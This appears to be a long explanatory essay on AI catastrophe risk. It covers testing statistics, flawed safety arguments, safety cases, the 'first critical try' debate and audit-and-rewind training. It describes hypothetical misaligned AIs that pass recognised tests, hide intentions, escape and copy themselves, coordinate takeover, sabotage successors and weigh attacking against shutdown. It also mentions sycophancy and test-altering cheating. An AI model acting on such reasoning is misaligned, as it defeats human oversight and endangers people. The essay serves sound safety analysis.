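The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose tests have put the failure rate below one in a billion, but 1% of real use happens under conditions that nobody tested. If the system fails once in a thousand times under those conditions, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the limit the tests seemed to establish. More tests under the original conditions would not reveal this. Waymo's record has the same limitation. Its cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record provides little evidence of how they would perform on an unmapped mountain road.

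Developers can't safely give an AI that might seize power a real chance to win, so they can't test what it would do with one. A patient misaligned AI would also pass every test it recognised as a test, so passing would not distinguish it from an aligned one. Someone who put the chance of misalignment at 10% before testing should still put it at 10% after a billion perfect trials. Real systems may be less consistent, in which case tests provide some evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use.

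A developer's past successes provide only modest reassurance. If every project has the same unknown chance of success, and the developer starts with no idea what it is, then after n successes in n projects the chance that the next succeeds is

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten safe models, the eleventh would have an 11/12 chance of being safe, leaving a risk of about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because it treats the new product as another of the same kind. Engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. Downer's account of aviation relies on airliners changing very little between models, whereas AI models change a great deal.

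The amount of testing needed also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The tester could conclude from the same test that the program will probably last a million hours only if they already believed nearly that much. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing of the most critical software but also states that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability. Confidence in extreme reliability therefore has to come mainly from an argument about how the system works.

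### When the argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. The total is

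10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A calculation that gives a far lower probability of catastrophe would not noticeably reduce the total risk. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. If his calculation had the same chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were also the same, the total risk would still be one in a million.

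A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A calculation can also fail because its assumptions are wrong, as the designers of Castle Bravo discovered. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. Checking his sums would not have revealed the error, because he had left out the extra heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

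The other 1 in 1,000, the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. It could be far lower, since a flaw in a proof that a toaster is safe does not make the toaster dangerous. If it were one in a million, the total risk in the example would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for the LHC, but they think anyone who wants to run it should have to argue that the number is low. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the remaining risk must be below 0.15%.

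That position seems to prohibit almost everything, since no argument is perfect. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone invents a disaster so large that even a minute probability of it outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people assign to an AI disaster are far from minute. It adds that NASA also had no large statistical trials to rely on when engineers warned about Challenger, and that people often have only rough expert judgements to go on.

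The possibility of error therefore matters most to a developer who claims that the risk is negligible. It would barely change an estimate of 10%. It also lowers very confident predictions of catastrophe. If an argument implies a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, but has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk would be 10%, the overall probability is about 82%.

A second argument can lower the total risk. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the first example drops to about two in a billion. The later safety analysis of the LHC combined arguments in this way: tiny black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and even stable, neutral ones would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments, like hydraulic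 systems, can fail together. If one in a hundred flaws in the first argument also ruined the second, the total would be about 11 in a billion, over five times higher.

### Choices that nobody can undo

Errors in a risk estimate would matter less if people could reverse the decisions they based on it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between preserving wild land and developing it permanently, when later information might show that development had been a mistake. They found that a planner who compares only the average outcomes will choose development too often, because the comparison leaves out option value, the benefit of keeping both choices open and deciding later with better information. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

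Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 10, but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 instead. A delay causes a loss of 1.

| Choice | If the technology is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −100 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and the delay reveals any danger | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Wait, but only acting can reveal the danger | 9 | −101 | 3.5 |

Waiting is the best choice if it reveals the danger and the worst if it doesn't. If waiting has a probability r of revealing a danger that exists, it is worth 3.5 + 5r, so it is better than acting now if r is above 20%.

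The best choice also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,000, acting now would be worth −40.5, while waiting for reliable information would still be worth 8.5. If acting were the only way to discover the danger, the best choice would be never to act, which is worth zero. People who consider extinction an enormous loss can therefore oppose building a superintelligence even if they think it would probably be safe.

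A town could sometimes learn by trying the technology at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the gain or loss, and holding back the rest until it saw the result. If the trial would reveal any danger, this plan would be worth 8.1, nearly as much as the informative delay. If the danger appeared only at full scale, the trial would look safe and the plan would be worth 3.6.

Two economic models of AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about this. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of a disaster over time. The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first, and faster later if no disaster has happened. They also find that a more productive technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly. If the damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's productivity,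 faster growth means there is more to lose by adopting it too early.

Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that regulators may learn about harms mainly by seeing people use AI. If so, delay has a downside and gives them little information, as in the last row of the table. Gans concludes that this generally favours faster adoption, so that problems are found sooner. The case is stronger if people can stop using the technology afterwards.

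Gans's assumption is realistic for many ordinary harms. For example, an employer is unlikely to discover every way that recruitment software treats people unfairly before anyone uses it to apply for a job. But the assumption fits a takeover badly, because people who learned of the danger by losing control could not use what they learned. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption isn't automatically right either. A delay is useful only if researchers can learn something important during it, or if developers will act on what they find. Waiting also does not stop a rival from continuing to build.

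### The evidence of survivors

Our species has existed for about 300,000 years. If we count each year as a trial without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 100,000. But nobody could have observed any other result, because an extinction would have left no people to look back on it.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors underestimate the risk of events that could have wiped them out. Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of being struck by an asteroid in some period, and a strike kills everyone 90% of the time. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would escape a strike and 5 would survive one. Only 5 of the 55 planets with survivors, or 9%, would have a crater. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of a strike would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger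 the error, and an event that always killed everyone would leave no trace in any survivor's past.

This problem has affected a safety argument about particle colliders. Before the LHC, physicists considered whether a collider on Long Island could destroy the Earth. They were reassured partly because natural particles had been striking planets with more energy for billions of years. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival couldn't settle the matter, because observers always find that their own planet has survived. They repaired the argument by using the Earth's age. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year.

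In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the supposed bias. Two equally common kinds of planet illustrate the objection. A catastrophe that kills everyone has a 10% chance of happening on safe planets and a 90% chance on dangerous ones. Of 100 planets of each kind, about 90 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones survive, so a survivor who knows only this should be 90% confident of living on a safe planet. An astronomer watching the planet from far away would reach the same conclusion on seeing it survive, so the survivor has no bias to correct.

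The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If all fifty marksmen in a firing squad missed, most people would suspect that they missed on purpose, even though the prisoner could not have observed any other outcome. This supports Thomas, because it treats survival as informative. The crater calculation correctly describes what survivors would find, but it leads them to the wrong estimate if they ignore the fact that they survived. In the first example, survival is less likely the more frequent strikes are, and accounting for this exactly cancels the correction.

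Philosophers have not agreed on how to reason about one's own existence, but the disagreement makes little difference to AI. If Thomas is right, 300,000 years of survival are good evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which were present throughout, but not about superintelligence. As far as anyone knows, people have spent zero years living alongside an AI able to overpower them, and the 3/n rule gives no estimate when n is zero.

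### Safety cases

When engineers can't demonstrate safety by testing alone, they often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under traditional rules, a company has to do specified tests, whereas in a safety case it has to explain why its tests, design and precautions make the risk acceptable. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

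A safety case with a poor argument does not show that a system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case was full of errors. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a formality.

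Researchers have started to adapt the method to AI. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, sets out an argument that an AI agent working inside a company would not leak secret data. Testers build models that try to steal the data in a simulated workplace, and measure how often the safeguards stop them. This partially answers the problem of the patient AI, because the test measures what an attacker could do and doesn't depend on the agent revealing its goals. If 300 serious attempts all failed, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 1% per attempt.

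The result would apply to the real agent only if the testers' models attacked at least as skilfully as the agent could, and if the safeguards worked as well in the company as in the imitation. Korbak and colleagues list both among the claims their case depends on. Neither is easy to establish for an AI that is smarter than the testers.

Another 2025 sketch, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, covers an AI that could do serious harm but has learned to be honest by debating against another AI. One of the sketch's four main claims is that the AI's work can tolerate some errors. That may be true of a research assistant whose results other people check, but it would be false of a system whose first serious error was a takeover.

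Writing down all the claims in an argument at least shows where it could fail. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. There is a 40% chance that at least one is false. If a false claim left a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be at least 0.4%, however convincing the case looked. Good numbers for such a calculation are hard to find. Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to assign them to a safety case about AI and cyberattacks in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025). They had difficulty quantifying their confidence, but the attempt helped them improve the case.

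Companies have also published arguments of this kind about real models. Anthropic released a report in October 2025 on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe, and a similar one in February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6. In both, Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the first report and agreed with its overall conclusion, which makes an undetected flaw in that report less likely. But a reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and the difference would be enormous if the outcome were extinction.

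The available arguments that an AI is safe will also change as AI improves. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides them into several types. A developer can argue that an AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it could cause one but would not. Tests of ability can support the first argument, and staged attacks can support the second. Once an AI can defeat its safeguards, the developer must rely on the third, for which a perfect record of good behaviour is the weakest evidence.

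## The first critical try in AI alignment

Developers who cannot stop an AI have to rely on its goals. The first critical try is the first time they do so with an AI that could disempower humanity. The argument for being afraid of it has five premises:

1. People will eventually build an AI that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. From then on, people are safe only if that AI does not want to try.
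3. Nobody can run a realistic test beforehand of what it will do once it has the option.
4. What developers learned from weaker systems may not hold for this one.
5. If it does overpower humanity, nobody can correct the mistake.

If all five are true, developers have to make the AI safe with methods that nobody has tested in the conditions that matter. Most of the disagreement is about how likely they are to fail, which is a separate question.

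### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares call the time when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone "Before", and the time when they could "After". In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that developers can run plenty of experiments Before, but the results have to hold After.

Suppose people are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of their country, and they first test him as the pretend dictator of a town. Bob behaves well. This shows very little, because a ruthless but sensible Bob would behave as well as a kind one while the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the bigger job. The test also never gives him the kind of option a real dictator has, such as ordering an army to intimidate parliament.

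The trial would still catch some tyrants, since not all of them can control themselves. If half of all candidates were ruthless and 30% of those misbehaved in the town, a candidate who behaved well would have a 41% chance of being ruthless, down from 50%. But the tyrants who passed and were promoted would be the patient and careful ones.

Developers could try to convince an AI that it has the power to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on AI systems dumb enough to be fooled. Someone who has built a weapon and understands it in detail is also in a different position from someone who has only been told they have one. Developers could instead study the AI's internal processes to predict what it would do. But they would then be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works, and that mind might change a lot as the AI grew smarter or built successors.

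Even an excellent theory can fail in new conditions. In another of their examples, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and will destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have a huge number of correct predictions on their side. But the true momentum of a spacecraft is larger than Newton's formula gives, by a factor of

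1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, the speed at which the Earth circles the Sun, the error is five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times Newton's figure. The scientists' only warnings would be small oddities such as the orbit of Mercury, and a regulator who stopped the launch because of them would look absurdly strict.

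### When a first try is alarming

Someone who sips from a newly opened bottle of water is also making a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses this example in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) to argue that the lack of a second chance is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely.

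People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, usually by practising in similar situations where mistakes do less harm. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that developers can't get enough of this practice, and that this claim needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the fact that a takeover would be permanent.

The phrase "getting it right" can also mislead, because success may not depend on anyone's skill. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their AI is only pretending to be aligned. Their training method may never produce such an AI, in which case everyone will be fine even if the developers are clumsy, or it may produce one every time. The 10% is the developers' uncertainty about which is true, and a more careful launch wouldn't change it. Carlsmith still considers such a launch extremely scary,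 and the fact that the answer was already fixed seems a poor reason to accept a one in ten chance of losing everything.

The argument therefore depends mostly on how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. It is nearly undeniable that they may not, but this possibility supports only a serious worry. Yudkowsky and Soares predict near-certain disaster, which requires that the lessons almost certainly won't carry over. Their main reason for expecting this is that scientific theories often fail when first used in very different conditions, and that people understand AI unusually badly. This is a good reason to expect some things to go wrong, but it is less clear that any of them would be fatal.

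### Four ways AIs could be able to win

The premise that some AI will be able to overpower humanity could also turn out to be false. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, and thinks people could avoid some of them even in a world full of superhuman AI:

| Kind | What AIs would have to do | How people could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over, with no help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
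| Coordination | Several AIs agree to take over together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them from conspiring |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs grab power at about the same time, without any agreement | Very difficult, because stopping them from conspiring is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs grab power over a longer period, without any agreement | Notice each case and regain control before the next |

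Carlsmith particularly wants people to prevent any single AI from being able to win, but they would probably need other AIs to do this. A company under attack by a superintelligent hacker may need a superintelligent defender, and an army may need AI weapons because its enemy has them. Using AIs to guard against each other makes people safer from any one of them but gives AIs as a group more power, just as a bank that hires more guards to watch its existing guards makes the guards as a group more powerful.

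People could avoid this problem by using software that answers questions but has no goals of its own, or technologies that make defence much easier than attack. They could also keep their AI agents from communicating in ways that nobody can monitor. Carlsmith thinks these measures may delay the day when AIs could win by working together, but that day will probably come, in his view, if development continues.

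AIs could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or a natural disaster might improve all their chances at once. One AI's open attempt might lead others to join in, or to act before people became more suspicious of them. Suppose one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto computers in one country, and a second later does the same elsewhere. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may lose control of both AIs if it comes within days.

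How much protection there is in having several AIs depends on how similar they are. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 5% chance of being misaligned. If any one of them could take over alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one is misaligned and able to do so. If a takeover would require all ten, the chance that all are misaligned is about one in ten trillion. But if there is a 2% chance that a flaw in a shared training method has made them all misaligned, the risk is at least 2% in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a scheme in which superintelligences police each other would itself have to work the first time.

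### What developers can learn first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he argues that they can still learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky of blurring this distinction. Similarly, someone's first parachute jump has to go right, but they can first practise the landing from a low platform.

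Researchers can build small models that show a particular alignment failure and test ways to fix it. They can study how an AI might change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is, without waiting for one that could take over. Christiano also doubts that developers will ever have to apply a method that works on a weak system directly to a vastly stronger one, because they can keep training and correcting their systems as the systems gradually become more capable.

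In the item of his 2022 list that introduces the first critical try, Yudkowsky says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from less powerful systems, so he doesn't quite hold the position that Christiano rejects. The two disagree about how much of that information will still be true at the first critical try.

Christiano agrees that an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, and that there may be no clear warning that everyone accepts. Engineers usually solve a problem because their product won't work until they do, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional one much harder. Researchers could be capable of finding out what they need to know, and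 companies could still go ahead without waiting for them.

Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) restates the problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only in situations where it couldn't cause a catastrophe, and it then has to behave well in situations where it could. It isn't always hard to predict good behaviour in an untested situation. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. But developers know much less about an AI than Carlsmith knows about his friend. They often can't tell whether its behaviour is good even in a safe test, they don't understand how it thinks, and it may be trying to mislead them. Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves, because an AI that is extremely good at persuasion could be dangerous just to talk to.

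Even after a successful first critical try, every later, more powerful system would need to be safe too. If each had a 10% chance of being catastrophically misaligned, the chance that at least one of ten would be misaligned is about 65%. But Carlsmith points out that an early success would be evidence that the method works, and that the AI could then help with the next system. If each success halved the risk of the next step, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total risk would never exceed about 19%, however many systems followed, and over half of it would come from the first system.

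By early 2026, many researchers had become less worried about having to get alignment right the first time. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that developers can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to defeat everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also thought safeguards could improve step by step with the models. But he described the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman.

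OpenAI's chief scientist was more worried that September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems face situations less and less like those they trained in. He says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also describes a security incident in which OpenAI's agents obeyed a limit against tricking people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned. Their training had generalised only partly to the new situation. Developers have become better at aligning current systems, but they still lack the theory they would need to predict how later ones will behave.

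### Whether small steps remove the problem

If each AI is only slightly more powerful than the last one tested, it is unclear why there should be a single leap to worry about. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that there is a wide range between powerless systems and ones that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to switch off but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range, where people can correct the problems they see.

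They also imagine parents using genetic engineering to have smarter children, generation after generation. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have had more than one try at making the technology safe. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a related objection with a story about raising dragons, in which slow growth doesn't help because the dragons, once fully grown, act together to burn their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows how dragons would behave, but people know something about AI. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far better at following instructions because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

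Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, applies the same idea to the would-be dictator. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Barak describes a series of Bobs who start as interns, become managers, and then actually govern a town and later a province. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly until one was in charge of the world. Yudkowsky replied that even if there is a smooth transition from failures people can learn from to failures that kill them, lessons from the first kind must still carry over to the second.

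The example of Newton's laws can support both sides of the argument. Their error in momentum is about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and 15% at half the speed of light, so scientists who sent out faster and faster test rockets would have discovered the problem long before the delivery. But an advanced AI might behave differently because it is being tested, which a rocket would not do.

Developing AI in small steps reduces the risk much more if developers can see failures. Suppose a single leap from today's systems to one that could win would have a 40% chance of producing a misaligned AI, and developers cover the same distance in ten steps with a 4% chance each. If they notice and fix every failure in the first nine steps, only the last one is dangerous, and the total risk is 4%. But if an AI that becomes misaligned along the way can hide this and pass its goals on to its successors,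 the total risk is about 34%, not much lower than for the single leap.

### Using each AI to align the next

Earlier AI systems could help developers check each new one. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, thinks people should ask whether humans can align an AI a little below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can align a slightly better one, and so on. He thinks they should stop asking whether humans can align a strong superintelligence.

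*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* turns this into a plan. Developers first train AI agents to do research projects that would take a human expert 12 months, and check that the agents follow instructions on them. They then ask the agents to build a successor that people can trust with 24-month projects. The weaker agents could check the successor's work by dividing it among many copies of themselves, or test the successor with questions whose answers they already know. No system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, and each generation has more labour available for checking.

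The first agents would only have to follow instructions on research similar to what they were trained on. They would not have to pass the "god emperor test", the post's name for the question of whether an AI with unlimited power would still leave democratic institutions in charge. Most humans would fail that test, including a seemingly kind college friend of the author's who would have replaced all living people with a substance designed to feel maximum pleasure. A later generation of agents might pass it.

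This plan is attractive, but it depends on the first AIs in the chain being reliable. A commenter objected that current AI still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. A computer can often detect that kind of cheating, for instance by checking whether the AI has altered the tests. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change would make the next AI more obedient or just better at evading its overseers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and therefore too dangerous to trust. The post's author answers that thousands of agents with ordinary research ability might be enough, and asks why they should suddenly want to take over. They might not want to, but they would already be powerful enough to sabotage their successors, so the first critical try could come at the beginning of the chain, when people might not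 recognise it.

### How a small gain opens a new option

*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that the danger depends on whether an AI can outwit people, which can change much faster than its underlying ability. Similarly, parents may see their child grow a steady centimetre a month until, one day, the child can reach the front-door latch.

Chess programs improved by about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. The post says that a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is d points stronger than an opponent has an expected score of

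1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

so moving from 10% to 90% takes about 760 points, or 15 years at that rate. Either way, people had many years in which computers won some games and lost others. AI coding agents changed faster. By the post's account they went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in nine months, between February and November 2025. Nine months is long enough for a company to notice what is happening, but short for a government that needs to pass a law.

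The change is sharper if a takeover needs several skills at once. The post lists escaping from the developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. If an AI has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it has a 6% chance of succeeding at all four. If it has a 90% chance at each, its chance of succeeding at all four is 66%. An AI may develop some of these skills before others, which would let people study the early ones in advance. But the early skills would keep improving, so the AI would already be very good at them when it gained the last one.

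The case for small steps depends heavily on whether AI systems learn to hide bad intentions before they become able to take over, and nobody knows which will come first. A commenter on Barak's post imagined that hiding them reliably takes much less ability than taking over. Developers could then catch and study only the weaker, clumsier schemers, which might differ in important ways from the ones that stayed hidden. If the ability to take over came first, people would see many more warnings.

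### The two first attempts compared

Developers and the AI each have some choice about when the first critical try happens. Developers decide when to train a more powerful system, although a rival may not wait. An AI decides when to attack, but people may catch or replace it while it waits, and *Can the AI afford to wait?* adds that ordinary training might change its goals.

People can also bring the first critical try forward by mistake. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes an AI that values its running time and might be shut down at any point. Suppose the first month is worth 1 to the AI and each later month is worth 1% less than the one before. With a 1% monthly chance of shutdown, obeying is worth about 50 in total, while running forever with no risk of shutdown would be worth 100. The paper assumes that an attack always succeeds.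 If an attack can fail, and fighting lowers the AI's total by 10 whatever the result, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. If the monthly chance of shutdown rises to 10%, obeying is worth only about 9, and a 19% chance of success is enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that people and AI might each have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

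Neither the AI nor its developers can be sure when it has become able to win. There may be no exact moment, since each new system might have only a somewhat better chance than the last. An AI that overestimates its abilities attacks too early and probably loses. Developers who overestimate the danger lose time and money, but if they underestimate it they may lose everything. The AI always has an opponent, while the developers have one only if the AI is misaligned.

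A partly failed takeover is usually worse for the AI than for people. If an AI seized North Korea and people then stopped it, they would be badly frightened but could learn a great deal, and the AI would probably be gone. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* gives this example but considers it implausible, because it expects only a narrow range between systems too weak to scare anyone and systems too strong to fail. People can also survive a partial failure in training. As Carlsmith notes, flawed training might produce an AI that sometimes lies or cheats but would still not try to take over the world.

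A single AI probably gets one attempt at causing a catastrophe, but many AIs may make attempts, and people have to survive all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If people learn enough from the first failed attempt to prevent further attempts, the total risk is 10%. If they learn nothing and six more attempts follow, it is 52%.

The difficulty of first tries protects people mostly by postponing the danger. Suppose first tries fail nine times in ten for builders and AIs alike. The builders have a 90% chance of producing a misaligned AI. If it attacks at once, it has a 10% chance of winning, so the risk of catastrophe is 9%. If it can wait until it has a 90% chance of winning, the risk is 81%. The builders could use the same delay to improve their methods. If they found and corrected enough misaligned systems to cut the chance of misalignment from 90% to 30%, the risk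 would be 27%, still three times the risk from an AI that couldn't wait.

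## What weaker systems and near misses can teach

Extra time helps developers only if they can learn what is wrong with their methods from the AI systems they already have. Since 2025, developers have found serious problems by testing models before release, by watching how people use them and by investigating accidents. But they can correct only the faults they find, and some corrections just make a fault harder to detect.

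### Learning from use

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment: it releases gradually stronger models, watches how people use them, and tries to correct problems before the next release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual change gives people and governments time to adapt, and that developers learn best from a tight feedback loop.

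In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, for about nine months. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that such caution made sense if a sudden leap to AGI was coming. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems and considers experience with each one the best preparation for the next.

The policy worked quickly in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had looked good, but none checked for flattery, although a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Users noticed the problem almost at once, and the company began to restore the previous version within days. Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, so user feedback had helped create the fault as well as expose it. OpenAI could correct it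 easily because people could see it and the old model was still available.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for learning by use in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology for work where mistakes can hurt people. An AI would therefore do many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one. In one thought experiment, an AI takes over the world because someone asked it to make as many paperclips as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system with so little common sense would have failed at much smaller tasks first.

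That reply is convincing about a stupidly literal AI, but less convincing about one that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception, and that defenders can examine a model from the inside. Developers can measure whether those tools keep up, and the recent measurements are mixed.

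Boaz Barak also expects lessons from current models to carry over, because he thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of them. But in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he points out that aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, and AI developers won't have that long. He puts more weight on detecting misuse than on training models to refuse, because a criminal can keep asking for a dangerous answer until one request gets through, but has to avoid detection every time.

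### Audit and rewind

Developers can also use trial and error before a model reaches the public. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers audit the model several times during training with many methods, such as asking unusual questions, staging temptations and examining its internal activity. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for an approximate cause, return to a copy saved before the problem arose and change the training from there. They repeat this until the signs disappear and keep monitoring the model after release.

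The plan doesn't require anyone to understand exactly why training succeeds or fails, or any single audit to be very reliable. If six audits each miss 40% of misaligned models and their mistakes are independent, all six will miss only 0.4% of these models. But if 3% of misaligned models can recognise every audit and behave well during it, at least 3% will pass all six.

Repeating the cycle also creates a problem, which Anthropic acknowledges. A model that finally passes may be aligned, or it may be the first one that the audits failed to catch. Suppose aligned models always pass, and the audits together miss 5% of misaligned ones:

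| Share of training attempts that produce an aligned model | Average number of attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the eventual success, because it suggests the training method rarely works. The table is also optimistic in keeping the audits' miss rate at 5%, because each change that removes a warning sign may teach the model not to show it. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent and varied audits might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three might go wrong after a handful of repeats.

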